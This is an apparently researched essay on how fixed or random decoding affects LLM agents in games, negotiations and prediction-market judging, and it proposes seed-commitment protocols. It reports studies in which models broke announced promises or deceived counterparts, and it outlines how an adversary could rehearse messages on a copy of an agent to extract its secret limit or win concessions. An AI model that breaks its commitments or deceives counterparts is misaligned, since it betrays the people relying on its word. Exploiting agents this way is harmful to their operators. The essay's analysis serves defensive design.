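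Models cooperate much more when software enforces their agreements. *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in three games, with and without contracts under which a player who broke the terms paid the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Contracts raised the players' total payoff in this game from 20 to 60. They raised it from 60 to 84 in a public goods game, where players pay into a common pot that grows and is then shared equally, and from 10.3 to 13.7 in Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly if players pick too many. The samples were small, with 10 runs for each of the simpler games and 5 for each version of Harvest.

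Yan and colleagues ran all their agents at temperature zero to get deterministic responses, and had no group at a higher temperature for comparison. Their outline of the prompt covers the rules, the history of play and the contract on offer, but not how the other agents decode. The gains therefore show the effect of enforced payments rather than of deterministic decoding.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to sustain cooperation among six models in four games. They scored payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 when they played once with no support and 0.59 when the game was repeated. The average rose to 0.70 with a mediator, which plays for those who delegate to it and follows a plan that all of them know, and to 0.80 with contracts. The models ran at temperature 1, but each could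 submit probabilities for its actions, and the experimenters then drew an action from these. The study therefore provides little evidence about a model's own sampling as a source of uncertainty. The researchers mention cooperation based on simulation only as a direction for later work.

An agent that needs to be trusted can gain by committing to an action that the other player sees. In the trust game studied by Tewolde and colleagues, an investor who faces a partner bound to share the returns gets 10 by investing fully and only 6 by holding back. The partner also gets 10, instead of the 4 it gets when neither cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues left out this one-sided commitment because, they said, defecting remains the dominant action. That is correct for the prisoner's dilemma, where the best response to a player bound to cooperate is to defect, but not for the trust game. An operator who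 fixes an agent's decoding makes at most a one-sided commitment, so fixing it can help an agent that needs to be trusted but would not get two agents out of a prisoner's dilemma.

Contracts written in ordinary language have to be interpreted. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents negotiated before a trading game, and another model, Qwen-3-235B, turned their agreement into a structured contract. This was partly to test how much vague terms contribute to enforcement failures.

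### Promises and signals that bind nobody

Without enforcement, a language model's promise is weak evidence of what it will do. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had models publicly announce their moves before playing one-shot games, and the models broke their word in 56.6% of scenarios on average. In games with two actions, they broke it more than 70% of the time when they could profit by doing so. Most of the time, their written reasoning showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise.

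In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded three models' private plans, announcements and moves over ten rounds of each of six games. When a model departed from its announcement, it had usually planned to do so already. The same model could be completely honest in one game and deceive almost every time in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others did not, which led to differences in payoff that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

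When an operator says that its agent decodes greedily, a counterpart that is itself a language model may or may not be swayed by the claim. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them and found that the effect on cooperation differed drastically from model to model. Gemini, Grok and Qwen-30B cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. If models react the same way to claims about decoding, an operator might persuade some of them to cooperate just by mentioning that its agent's decoding had been checked, whatever the result.

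### Strategies that others can read

A few experiments come closer to the theory because they let one player see how another will decide. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each strategy is a short document that everyone can read. One player has a sum of money and either splits it equally or keeps it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, makes the decision by applying that player's document to the recipient's, so the player cannot publish one rule and follow another.

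Among nine strategies, the one that shared only with those that would share with it scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1. Always taking came last, at 40.4, only because nearly every other strategy could read it and refused to share with it. Glass also repeated all 81 decisions with two other models, which matched the original in 96% and 98% of cases. A published rule therefore leaves a little uncertainty if the counterpart doesn't know which model will apply it.

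Some evidence on temperature itself comes from repeated games. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) ran an agent based on Mixtral, an open model, at a temperature of only 0.1 against an opponent that never defected. The agent's defection rate could be close to zero or above 60% with identical prompts. In the trust game, Alice should lend to an agent with the lower rate and walk out on one with the higher, but she could not tell which she was facing by reading the prompt. By contrast, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) found almost deterministic behaviour at temperature zero in every model it tested in a two-player game.

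The most direct evidence that randomness makes a strategy harder for a language model to predict comes from a test using computer programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Across the models, accuracy was significantly lower for programs that used random numbers. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the researchers determined the right answer by running each program, and a random program's result could vary between runs. People wrote these programs by hand, and such code is far easier to read than a language model's weights.

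Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent could read its opponent's program from the previous round before writing its own. But the opponent could rewrite its program at the same time, so even an agent that understood the old code perfectly could not be sure what the new code would do. Alice has the same problem if Bob can send a different robot after she has checked the first.

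## When being predictable harms the agent

Bob gains in the trust game because Alice uses what she learns about his robot to decide whether to lend. A counterpart with different interests may use the same knowledge to beat the agent's next move, work out a secret, or find a message that makes the agent concede. Even an operator who wants the counterpart to know what the agent will do may earn more by committing to probabilities over several actions than to a single action.

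### Direct conflict

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An agent that picks each move with probability one third wins, loses and ties equally often against any opponent who can't see the draw, so it averages 0. An opponent who knows the seed wins every round, which lowers the agent's average to −1.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers all two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses it to explain when revealing one's odds is safe. Let u be the first player's expected payoff, a and b single moves by the first and second player, and p and q their odds over moves. The theorem is:

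max over p of min over b of u(p, b) = min over q of max over a of u(a, q)

The left side is the payoff the first player can guarantee even if the second player knows p and picks the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first player to. Because the two are equal, a player who has chosen the best odds loses nothing by announcing them, as long as the draw stays private. In rock-paper-scissors, both sides equal 0, and the best odds are one in three for each move. Playing these odds gives up the chance to exploit a weak opponent, such as one who always plays scissors.

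Sampling alone does not make a language model choose its moves with the right odds. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, each model played 500 games of ten rounds at temperature 1 against a program that countered its most likely next move. A large Llama 3.1 model trained to follow instructions lost 67% of rounds and won 17%, while the base model, without that training, lost 49% and won 34%. In hide and seek, a player who hides at random should escape about 86% of the time. The base model escaped 75.5% of the time and the instruction-trained model 31%.

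A higher temperature doesn't reliably solve this. Foster told models to choose between two letters with stated odds, and at every temperature the three open models missed most of the targets by a significant margin. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 picked the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies where the odds were unequal, even when that letter was supposed to have only a two-thirds chance. Foster also showed models their own earlier choices and asked for even odds. Gemma 4 then chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. An opponent who noticed this could predict the tenth choice from the first nine.

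A tool that returned a random number cut the models' average error in following the stated odds from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In matching pennies, though, the models could choose whether to use the tool. Gemma 4 asked for a number in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetrical, but in only 7% when Row's prize for Top was higher. Foster estimated what an opponent could gain by using half of each model's replies to choose the best fixed response, then playing it against the other half. Against four of the six models, the opponent would have earned about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium.

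In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) help a model randomize its choices without a tool. They ask the model to write a random string and compute its choice from that, for example by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of options. With three options, the string "k7Q" gives 107 + 55 + 81 = 243, whose remainder of 0 could stand for rock, and "k7R" gives 244, whose remainder of 1 could stand for paper. The method helped a model mix its moves in rock-paper-scissors against programs designed to exploit patterns.

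If an agent chooses its move by generating a string and computing the move from it, fixed decoding would defeat the method, because an opponent with a copy of the agent could generate the same string. A model that decodes greedily can still act unpredictably if its input includes a random number from a private tool. An operator who needs unpredictable moves should supply the random number from outside and, where the right odds are known, tell the model exactly how to use it.

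### Secrets

An agent may need to keep a secret even from a counterpart it wants to cooperate with. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) imagine that Bob would have to put his profits from a deal with Alice into a password-protected account. If she can predict his exact choices, she can predict the password and take the money, so he refuses the deal.

In their worked version, the account holds an amount x and there are three possible passwords. Alice gets 0 if she leaves the account alone. If she guesses correctly, she gains x + 1 and Bob loses x + 1, where the extra 1 stands for her satisfaction and his annoyance. If she guesses wrongly, she is caught and loses 2(x + 1). When Bob picks the password at random, a guess is worth

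(1/3)(x + 1) − (2/3) · 2(x + 1) = −(x + 1)

to Alice, so she doesn't try. A check that reveals only Bob's odds tells her that each password has a probability of one third, which doesn't help her. A check that reveals his exact choice gives her the password.

Kovařík and colleagues use this example to prove their theorem 5.11, which states that in some games an odds-only check creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium without checking, while an exact check does not. They take the game in which Alice can trust the robot partially, add the password stage, and let either player refuse to deal, which gives both players −200. A theft would leave Bob with −201, so refusing is slightly better for him than being robbed. If an exact check costs Alice less than 0.1, Bob refuses at least 90% of the time, and both do far worse than the 0 they would get if she walked out. With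 an odds-only check that costs just under 0.1, the same calculation as in the partial-trust game gives Alice about 5.8 and Bob about 17.2.

An agent that generated a password by sampling with a known seed would have Bob's problem. Its operator can avoid this by having a separate program generate the password from private randomness, and by fixing the decoding only for decisions the counterpart needs to predict.

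An agent's most valuable secret in a negotiation is often its limit. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of negotiating agents in which every seller's prompt contains a minimum price and an instruction never to reveal it. A buyer with an exact copy of the seller, including its prompt, could read the minimum or find it by lowering trial offers until the copy refused. Private randomness in the decoding would give little protection, because the buyer could run the copy repeatedly and still learn roughly where the refusals begin.

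Schelling's house buyer gained by revealing a limit of $16,000. If he had used an agent whose prompt included the house's full value to him, $20,000, a seller with a copy of the agent could have asked for nearly that much. An operator who plans to let others run its agent should therefore include in the prompt only the limit it wants to be held to.

A price on simulating an agent can also protect it. In an example from the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, Bob chooses between a joint project with Alice and an unfair guessing game that he is almost certain to win if she can't simulate him. At a price of 101, simulating Bob is worthwhile for Alice if she fears he will choose the guessing game, but not if she only wants to take advantage of him in the joint project. The researchers adjust the payoffs to create cases where the players prefer a price above zero, even though Alice sometimes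 pays it.

### Rehearsal on a copy

A seller who tests messages on a copy of a purchasing agent can also search for one that wins a concession, such as a waived inspection. Suppose each wording of the request has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one of 1,000 wordings succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

and 3,000 wordings raise it to 95%. If a run costs a cent, the seller spends $10 on average before finding one that works. Against a deterministic agent with the same input, that wording then works for certain in the real negotiation.

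How much private randomness helps depends on why the successful attempt succeeded. If it succeeded purely because of a lucky draw, the wording still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance in the real negotiation, and the rehearsal was worthless. More realistically, some wordings are better than others. The seller might find one that wins the concession 20% of the time, though it would still fail in four out of five real negotiations. Finding it also takes more work, because one run is weak evidence of how well a wording works. A wording that good would succeed at least once in 20 runs 99% of the time, so testing 1,000 wordings this way takes 20,000 runs.

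A seller with a copy of the agent can experiment on it without the operator noticing. Otherwise, the seller has to experiment on the real agent, and the operator can notice hundreds of strange requests and stop replying.

A message that works on one agent may also work on many others. Foster suggests that experience against one agent could help an opponent exploit others that use the same model with similar prompts, although he leaves open whether opponents learn to do this in practice. Fixed decoding increases this danger. If a company runs 10,000 purchasing agents with the same prompt and seed, a message that wins a concession from one will win it from every other agent whose input is otherwise the same. If each agent had its own private seed, a message that succeeded with one because of a lucky random draw would not succeed with all the rest.

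The operator can draw a new private seed after each message arrives, but this also removes the predictability that a well-meaning seller might want. Another defence is to enforce the limit in ordinary code. If the code blocks every payment above $16,000, no message to the model can raise the limit, and the seller can still predict the refusal.

### Evidence from negotiation and markets

Recent tests of negotiating agents do not measure how much a counterpart gains from knowing how an agent decodes. The closest is a temperature comparison by Liu and colleagues, whose agents bargain over goods, meals, rides and flats. On 32 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 42.4, 42.6 and 41.9 out of 100 at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, scored 24.2, 24.5 and 24.1. Temperature made almost no difference to their scores, but no agent faced an opponent that knew its settings or had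 a copy of it. The score mainly rewards the total value of a deal, and a lower price only moves value from the seller to the buyer, so one side could exploit the other without changing the score much.

Liu and colleagues also let Qwen's agents test messages against a simulated opponent before choosing one, which raised the score from 24.5 to 25.9. The gain was small partly because such a search can rank messages only as well as the model can infer the other side's preferences. A counterpart with an exact copy of the agent would not have that limitation, so this result probably understates how much it could gain by testing messages first.

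An outcome can be predictable even when the wording varies. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents negotiate a regulation for up to fifteen turns, after which an authority decided any open issues. Of 315 runs in which the agents kept no structured notes, 314 ended without agreement. In one scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning took a different path in each of its 15 runs but never reached agreement. Control runs ruled out temperature as the cause. A counterpart could have predicted these outcomes without knowing any seed.

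Other studies varied something else:

- *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) compared nine language models from three families and three size classes with rule-based and other negotiators.
- *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) set out to isolate the effect of the model in supply-chain bargaining, and found that more capable models realised more of the available value.
- *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people with two models and two styles of prompt, all at a temperature of 0.5.

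The case that predictability harms negotiating agents therefore rests on theory and on simple games.

### When odds beat any fixed action

So far, the agent has wanted to hide its move. But suppose a purchasing agent must decide whether to inspect each delivery of parts, and its operator wants the supplier to know the agent's policy. The supplier ships either cheap or good parts before learning whether the agent will inspect them. The table lists the agent's payoff first and the supplier's second.

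| | Supplier ships cheap parts | Supplier ships good parts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent skips the inspection | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Agent inspects | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Good parts are worth 2 more to the agent than cheap ones, and inspecting always lowers its payoff by 1. The supplier does best by sending cheap parts if the agent doesn't inspect and good parts if it does, perhaps because the supplier earns a bonus for passing.

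Without a commitment, the agent never inspects, since skipping saves 1 whatever the supplier has shipped. The supplier expects this and ships cheap parts, so the agent gets 2. If the agent commits to inspecting every delivery, the supplier ships good parts and the agent gets 3.

Now let the agent commit to skipping with probability s. The supplier expects s from cheap parts and 1 − s from good ones, so it ships good parts as long as s is below one half. The agent then earns

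4s + 3(1 − s) = 3 + s

which approaches 3.5 as s rises to one half. At exactly one half the supplier is indifferent, and the agent gets 3.5 if the supplier resolves the tie in its favour. If it can't count on that, it can skip 49% of the time and get 3.49. Its gain over constant inspection comes at the supplier's expense, whose payoff falls from 1 to about 0.5. The supplier also needs a way to check that the agent keeps to its odds.

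This only works if the supplier doesn't know the draw when it ships. If the agent skips half of its inspections but the supplier has the seed, the supplier ships good parts when an inspection is coming and cheap parts when it isn't. The agent then averages 2.5, less than it would get by always inspecting. More generally, Conitzer notes that committing to odds differs from choosing at random which action to commit to, because in the second case the follower sees the result before it moves.

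The example has the same structure as one that Conitzer uses, with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs. He also describes a general method for finding the best odds, which he and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006. For each action b* that the follower could take, the method looks for the odds p that make b* a best response and give the leader the most. If L and F are the leader's and follower's payoffs, the problem is:

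maximise Σ p(a) · L(a, b*)

subject to Σ p(a) · [F(a, b*) − F(a, b)] ≥ 0 for every follower action b

where the sums run over the leader's actions and the odds add up to 1. The leader solves this once for each follower action and keeps the best result. In the inspection game, the best odds that lead to cheap parts earn 2 and the best that lead to good parts earn 3.5. These are linear programs, which computers can solve efficiently even for large games. For Nash equilibria of general two-player games, no comparably fast method is known.

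In a two-player game, being able to commit to a probability for each action never hurts a leader who uses it well. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) explains that the leader can always commit to the probabilities it would use in its favourite Nash equilibrium and do at least as well as in that equilibrium. Committing to a single action can leave the leader worse off, as in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent who knows the leader will play rock can win by playing paper.

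Ties complicate this argument, because an indifferent follower may choose the response that is worse for the leader. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) showed that the leader's possible payoffs then form an interval, which shrinks to a single value in games without special coincidences among the payoffs. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proved that, as a set, these payoffs are at least as high as the leader's payoffs in Nash equilibrium and in correlated equilibrium, where the players act on signals from a shared random source. Most of these conclusions fail with three or more players, so an agent that deals with several suppliers at once can't rely on them.

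An operator may not know whether anyone will read the odds it publishes. Conitzer describes a class of security games in which this doesn't matter. A defender spreads guards over several targets, and an attacker picks one to attack. If guards who can protect a set of targets can also protect any subset of it, the best odds to commit to are also equilibrium odds when the attacker can't see them. The defender can therefore use the same odds whether or not the attacker sees them.

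The best arrangement for an agent depends on what its counterpart can learn and how it will use the knowledge:

| Situation | What serves the agent best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The counterpart must trust the agent first and has to pay for a check | A fixed action | If the check shows only odds, the agent can shade them until checking is not worth the price |
| The counterpart sees the odds for free and moves before the draw is known | Committed odds | The agent can sometimes take the cheaper action without changing the response |
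| One side's gain is the other's loss | Private randomness | A known move loses, while well-chosen odds are safe even if published |
| The agent has to create a password or another secret | Private randomness for the secret | An exact copy would reveal it |
| The counterpart can rehearse messages on a copy | Private randomness, or a fixed limit in ordinary code | A wording that worked on the copy may fail, or cannot change the limit |

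## Committing to published odds instead of a fixed action

The purchasing agent can skip nearly half of its inspections and still get good parts, but only if the supplier learns the result of the draw after shipping and can then verify the result. The operator therefore has to fix the seed before the supplier ships and reveal it afterwards.

### When the counterpart learns the seed

Suppose the supplier has the agent's model, prompt and other settings. The date on which it learns the seed then determines what the operator has promised:

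| The supplier learns the seed | What the operator has promised | What the supplier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Before it ships | A definite action for each delivery (a pure commitment) | Every decision, in advance |
| After it ships | Odds over the two actions (a mixed commitment) | Every decision, afterwards |
| Never | Nothing about any single delivery | How often the agent inspects over many deliveries |

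Counting inspections is a weak check on whether an agent follows its published odds. If the agent claims to inspect 51% of deliveries, the observed rate over 100 deliveries has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The operator could also keep the overall rate at 51% while skipping every delivery that would be expensive to inspect.

An operator may commit to a fixed action without meaning to. Gensyn, which sells tools for reproducible inference, sets the seed in its software kit to 12345 by default. An agent that uses a well-known default seed still samples, but anyone who has the rest of its input can compute the result.

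### Searching for a convenient seed

Revealing the seed afterwards proves little if the operator was free to choose it. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of taking an action. Once the counterpart has moved, the operator can try seeds on its own server until the agent takes that action, then present the successful seed as the only one it used. This takes 20 tries on average, or 20 cents at a cent a run, and 59 tries give a 95% chance of success. An action with a 49% chance takes about two tries on average.

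A replay can't expose this cheat, because the chosen seed does produce the claimed output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore assumes that an attacker cannot choose seeds or "grind" them by restarting until the right draw appears. The paper proposes a way to catch servers that smuggle out a model's weights in its replies, and the method's guarantees "degrade sharply" without that assumption.

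### Sealing the seed with a hash

The operator can give up its freedom to choose by sending the supplier a hash of the seed before the supplier ships. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint, or to recover a file from its fingerprint except by guessing. When the operator later reveals the seed, the supplier hashes it and compares the result with the original fingerprint.

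A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in about four seconds, so the supplier could learn the seed before shipping. To prevent this, the operator hashes the seed together with a long random number, sends the result, H(seed, random number), and later reveals both inputs. If the random number has 128 bits, the same computer would need about 10²² years to try every possibility. A hash of a short prompt, or of a single word such as "inspect", needs the same protection.

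The hash stops the operator from changing the seed later, but the operator can still choose a seed that gives the action it wants. In the inspection game, nothing the supplier does alters the agent's input, so the operator can run the agent with different seeds in advance and commit to one that gives "skip". The supplier then believes there is a 51% chance of an inspection, when the operator has secretly ruled one out.

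Searching for a seed in advance is harder when the operator hasn't seen the message the agent will answer, but the operator can still make one answer more likely. In the earlier example of an offer, "accept" had a logit of 2.0 and "reject" had 1.5. If the decision is always the first token, and the software draws its noise from the seed alone, the operator knows the noise before any offer arrives. About one seed in 20 gives "reject" noise above 3, for a total above 4.5. If the operator picks such a seed and "accept" gets a typical noise of 0.4, the agent will accept only an offer that raises the logit of "accept" from 2.0 to more than 4.1.

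The operator also sees the result first. If it doesn't like the draw, it can claim that the server crashed and ask to start again with a new seed. One such restart would reduce the chance of an inspection from 51% to 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%. A supplier who expected this would ship cheap parts.

### A seed from both sides

Searching for a favorable seed in advance doesn't help the operator if the supplier contributes to the seed. The operator commits to a hidden random number a, the supplier ships and sends its own random number b, and the operator then reveals a. Both sides compute the seed as H(a, b). The seed is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random and the other couldn't see that number before choosing.

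The order and the seal both matter. If both numbers were sent openly, whoever sent the second could try many values and send the one that suited them best. If a were badly sealed, a supplier who guessed it could likewise search for a b that makes the agent skip the inspection, and then ship cheap parts.

Some systems let one side supply all the randomness. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a program that proves mathematically that a server ran a stated model correctly, including its sampling. The client chooses a number that determines the seed, so the server cannot pick it. This protects a customer who pays for honest computation, but it would be dangerous for an agent negotiating with its client. Because Sable is meant for models with public weights, the client could try thousands of numbers on its own copy and send the one that wins a concession. To prevent this, the operator needs to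 add a sealed number of its own.

Larger groups can build a seed from everyone's contributions. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking models that run across many computers, each computer posts a hash of its intermediate results, and the seed is a hash of all these hashes. The seed selects which results to audit rather than which tokens to output. In any such scheme, a participant who can read everyone else's hashes before posting its own can compute the seed for several versions of its data and post the hash that gives the safest seed. Participants can prevent this by exchanging sealed versions of their hashes before revealing any of them.

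The operator can still quit when the seed is joint. It knows a, so it can compute the seed as soon as b arrives, while the supplier has to wait for the operator to reveal a. Adding more rounds of messages doesn't fully solve this. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that a party who is free to quit can bias a two-party coin flip at least slightly, however many messages the two exchange.

The usual answer is to make quitting expensive. The operator can leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if it doesn't reveal *a* by a deadline. The deposit has to be worth more than the operator could gain by escaping a bad draw, which is hard to arrange when the stakes vary. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that monitoring and penalties fall short when a few outcomes carry very large payoffs. They mention incidents in which someone exploited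 lopsided payoffs in such commitments, causing a $20 million loss.

### Public randomness

The two sides can also take the seed from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that publishes a value every minute. The operator and supplier might agree on Monday to use the value for noon on Friday, when the parts will already be on a truck. They hash that value with the delivery number so that two deliveries on the same day get different seeds.

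Neither side can choose this seed, and both learn it at the same moment. The operator can still refuse to inspect, but it can no longer pretend that the draw never happened. The people who run the beacon could choose its value, or see it early and sell it to one side. Several organisations can reduce this risk by producing the value jointly, so that no small group of them can predict it. The agreement also has to name the exact minute whose value counts, because an operator that may decide this on Friday can wait for a value it likes.

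A blockchain can serve as a beacon because each new block contains data that is hard to predict. Whoever runs the computer that assembles the block has some influence over that data and might discard a block with an unfavorable value. They also see other people's transactions before they are final. Sun and colleagues describe how these block producers simulate the pending trades and insert their own immediately before or after them. A supplier who sends its move through a blockchain should therefore seal the move as well.

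### Verifiable random functions

Joint seeds require an exchange of messages for every decision, and beacons require trust in whoever runs them. *Verifiable Random Functions* (Micali, Rabin and Vadhan, 1999) presents a method that needs neither. It starts from functions that turn a secret key and an input into a random-looking value. With these functions alone, the key's owner can lie about any value, because nobody else can compute it. Publishing the key would expose a lie but would also let everyone predict all future values.

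A verifiable random function has a secret key and a public key. For any input, the owner uses the secret key to compute a value and a proof that the value is correct. Anyone can check the proof with the public key, but only the owner can compute the value for a new input. The owner can prove only one value per input, even if the public key is badly chosen. Micali and colleagues therefore regard the public key as a commitment to the whole function.

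Their construction relies on roots being hard to compute in modular arithmetic. The public key contains a large number m and a number r. Each input has its own prime exponent e, larger than m, and the value for that input is the number v for which v^e leaves the remainder r when divided by m. With m = 33, r = 2 and e = 37, the value is 8. Anyone can confirm this by raising 8 to the 37th power and dividing by 33. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 times 11 can easily find the 8, but the owner can keep the factors secret if m is large enough. Further steps turn these values into random-looking bits and allow inputs of any length.

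The purchasing agent's operator could publish one public key and use it for every delivery. The function would take the delivery number and any message from the supplier as input, and its output would be the seed. The supplier couldn't predict the seed, and the operator couldn't search for a better one because it can prove only one seed for each delivery.

If the operator already knew the delivery numbers, it could still try many keys before publishing one. In the use that Micali and colleagues call the most obvious, the owner publishes the key once, where nobody can change it, which at least prevents the operator from switching keys later. A bad key is also a problem, because their definition guarantees a single value per input for every key, but random-looking values only for a key generated honestly. In the small example, setting r to 1 would make every value 1. Hashing the function's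 value with a random number from the supplier prevents the operator from arranging the seeds in this way. The operator could also get a new draw by altering the input, such as by cancelling a delivery and giving it a new number. It can still withhold a value because it computes each one first, so it needs a deposit here too.

### A full protocol

The following protocol uses a joint seed and a deposit. The agent answers with a single token, either "inspect" (logit 2.00) or "skip" (logit 1.96). At temperature 1, the odds are 51% for "inspect" and 49% for "skip".

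1. The operator writes a file that specifies the exact weights, software version, prompt, context and temperature, the rule for turning a seed into noise, and a deadline. It sends the file to the supplier, and both record its hash, C. The supplier runs the model once, reads the two logits and confirms the odds.
2. The operator picks a random 256-bit number a, sends the supplier A = H(a, C, delivery number) and places a deposit with a third party.
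3. The supplier ships good or cheap parts in a sealed box. When the carrier has the box, the supplier sends its own random 256-bit number b.
4. The operator computes the seed, H(a, b, C, delivery number).
5. The operator runs the agent with this seed. If the noise is 0.2 for "inspect" and 0.9 for "skip", the totals are 2.20 and 2.86, so the agent skips the inspection.
6. The operator announces the result and reveals a before the deadline, or loses the deposit.
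7. The supplier checks that a matches A, computes the seed, reruns the agent and confirms that it chose to skip.

Including C ties the draw to one version of the agent, so if the operator edits the prompt after step 2, the revealed number no longer matches A. The operator needs a new value of a for every delivery because the supplier could otherwise compute the next seed in advance. The deposit must exceed 1, the agent's cost of an inspection.

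The context in step 1 contains no text from the supplier, who could otherwise test delivery notes on a copy until it found one that made an inspection unlikely. An agent that has to answer an offer must have the other party's text in its context. In that case, the operator commits to a rule that gives odds for each possible offer and includes the offer in the hash in step 4. If the operator wants to keep its prompt private, it can send only C in step 1. The supplier then knows that the prompt will stay the same but can't work out the odds.

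Step 7 requires software that accepts a seed for each request and repeats its arithmetic exactly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, does both. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens match on ordinary servers when the provider and the checker share a seed, so one mismatch doesn't prove cheating and the supplier needs a statistical check. The file should include the software version because an update can change the output. Gensyn warns that its current release may not reproduce some results from earlier releases.

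Even a perfect replay shows only what the agent decided. The supplier needs another way to find out whether anyone opened the box.

### AI judges for prediction markets

One proposal for prediction markets comes close to such a protocol. After people bet on an event, somebody has to decide what happened, and that person often holds a bet too. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the political economist Andrew Hall proposes letting an AI model decide, with the exact model and prompt recorded on a blockchain when the market opens. Traders could then study the model before betting. Hall argues that mistakes are acceptable as long as the model is predictable, but he doesn't discuss temperature or seeds.

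Gensyn launched a market of this kind, Delphi, on April 22, 2026, according to its press release. Gensyn's *Create a Market* explains that a market's creator chooses the judge model, lists the data sources and writes the prompt before trading starts. The company told The Block that nobody can change the model's weights after that point. Each market runs on its own blockchain contract, which Gensyn cannot rewrite after launch, according to the company's *Building Delphi*.

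The creator settles the market after trading closes. If the judge is a model that Gensyn calls verifiable, the creator looks up the data, adds it to the prompt, runs the model in Gensyn's reproducible software and submits a receipt. Gensyn's *Receipts* lists what the receipt covers, including hashes of the prompt, the sampling parameters and the output tokens. Anyone can rerun the job and compare the result. The receipt can't show that the data was true. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* gives the example of a market on whether oil will pass $120. The check still succeeds if the creator of that market enters the wrong price.

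Gensyn's documents don't show that the creator has to fix the randomness before trading. Its software samples by default, at temperature 1. The guide to creating a market doesn't mention temperature or a seed, and the list of what a receipt contains has no entry for the seed, which the software stores in another file. If creators can change the seed, they can search for one that gives the answer they want. Even with the seed fixed at 12345, they can reword or reformat the data, which they add last, and run the judge again. They may have a reason to do so, because they keep a position in their own markets. The step-by-step guides are in the test-network part of Gensyn's documentation, so the live service may differ. For example, a hosting company can run the judge for some partner markets.

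A formula in Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* makes it possible to estimate the damage from a seed search. In the design it proposes, the judge's answer stands unless a share α of votes overturns it. An attacker who wants a wrong result needs a share α of the votes to overturn a correct answer, but only 1 − α to protect a wrong one. If the judge is wrong with probability ε, Gensyn defines the system's vulnerability as

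max{ (1 − ε)(1 − α), ε · α }

With ε at 5% and α at 95%, both terms are 4.75%. This assumes that the judge's answer doesn't depend on who has bet on what. Gensyn says that committing the weights and fixing the prompt can approximate this independence. But suppose the 5% of errors come from sampling, and a creator who has bet on the wrong answer tries up to 20 seeds. The creator gets that answer with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, which raises the vulnerability to 0.64 × 0.95, or 61%. The argument therefore requires a seed that the creator can't influence, such as a beacon value published after the creator submits the data.

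Under the rules in Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, a Delphi market creator who doesn't settle within 24 hours loses the money it put in to start trading, and all participants get a refund. This penalty discourages quitting as long as the creator would lose more by quitting than by settling. A creator who put in $1,000 but stood to lose $5,000 on bets made through another account would do better to miss the deadline and have those bets refunded.

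Creators can instead choose a commercial model such as GPT-5.3 or Claude 4.6, run the prompt themselves and paste in the reply. Nobody else can reproduce that reply exactly, so a creator could run the prompt several times and submit the reply they prefer. Gensyn acknowledges that traders have to trust the creator and the cloud provider.

GenLayer, another blockchain project, randomises the choice of judge instead. GenLayer's *How it Works* says that several validators are selected at random, each running its own AI model. One proposes a decision and the others check it with their models. If they disagree, more validators join until a majority agrees. The proposing validator could still rerun its model to get a different answer, but it would then need agreement from validators whose models and random draws it doesn't control.

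## Two agents that try to predict each other

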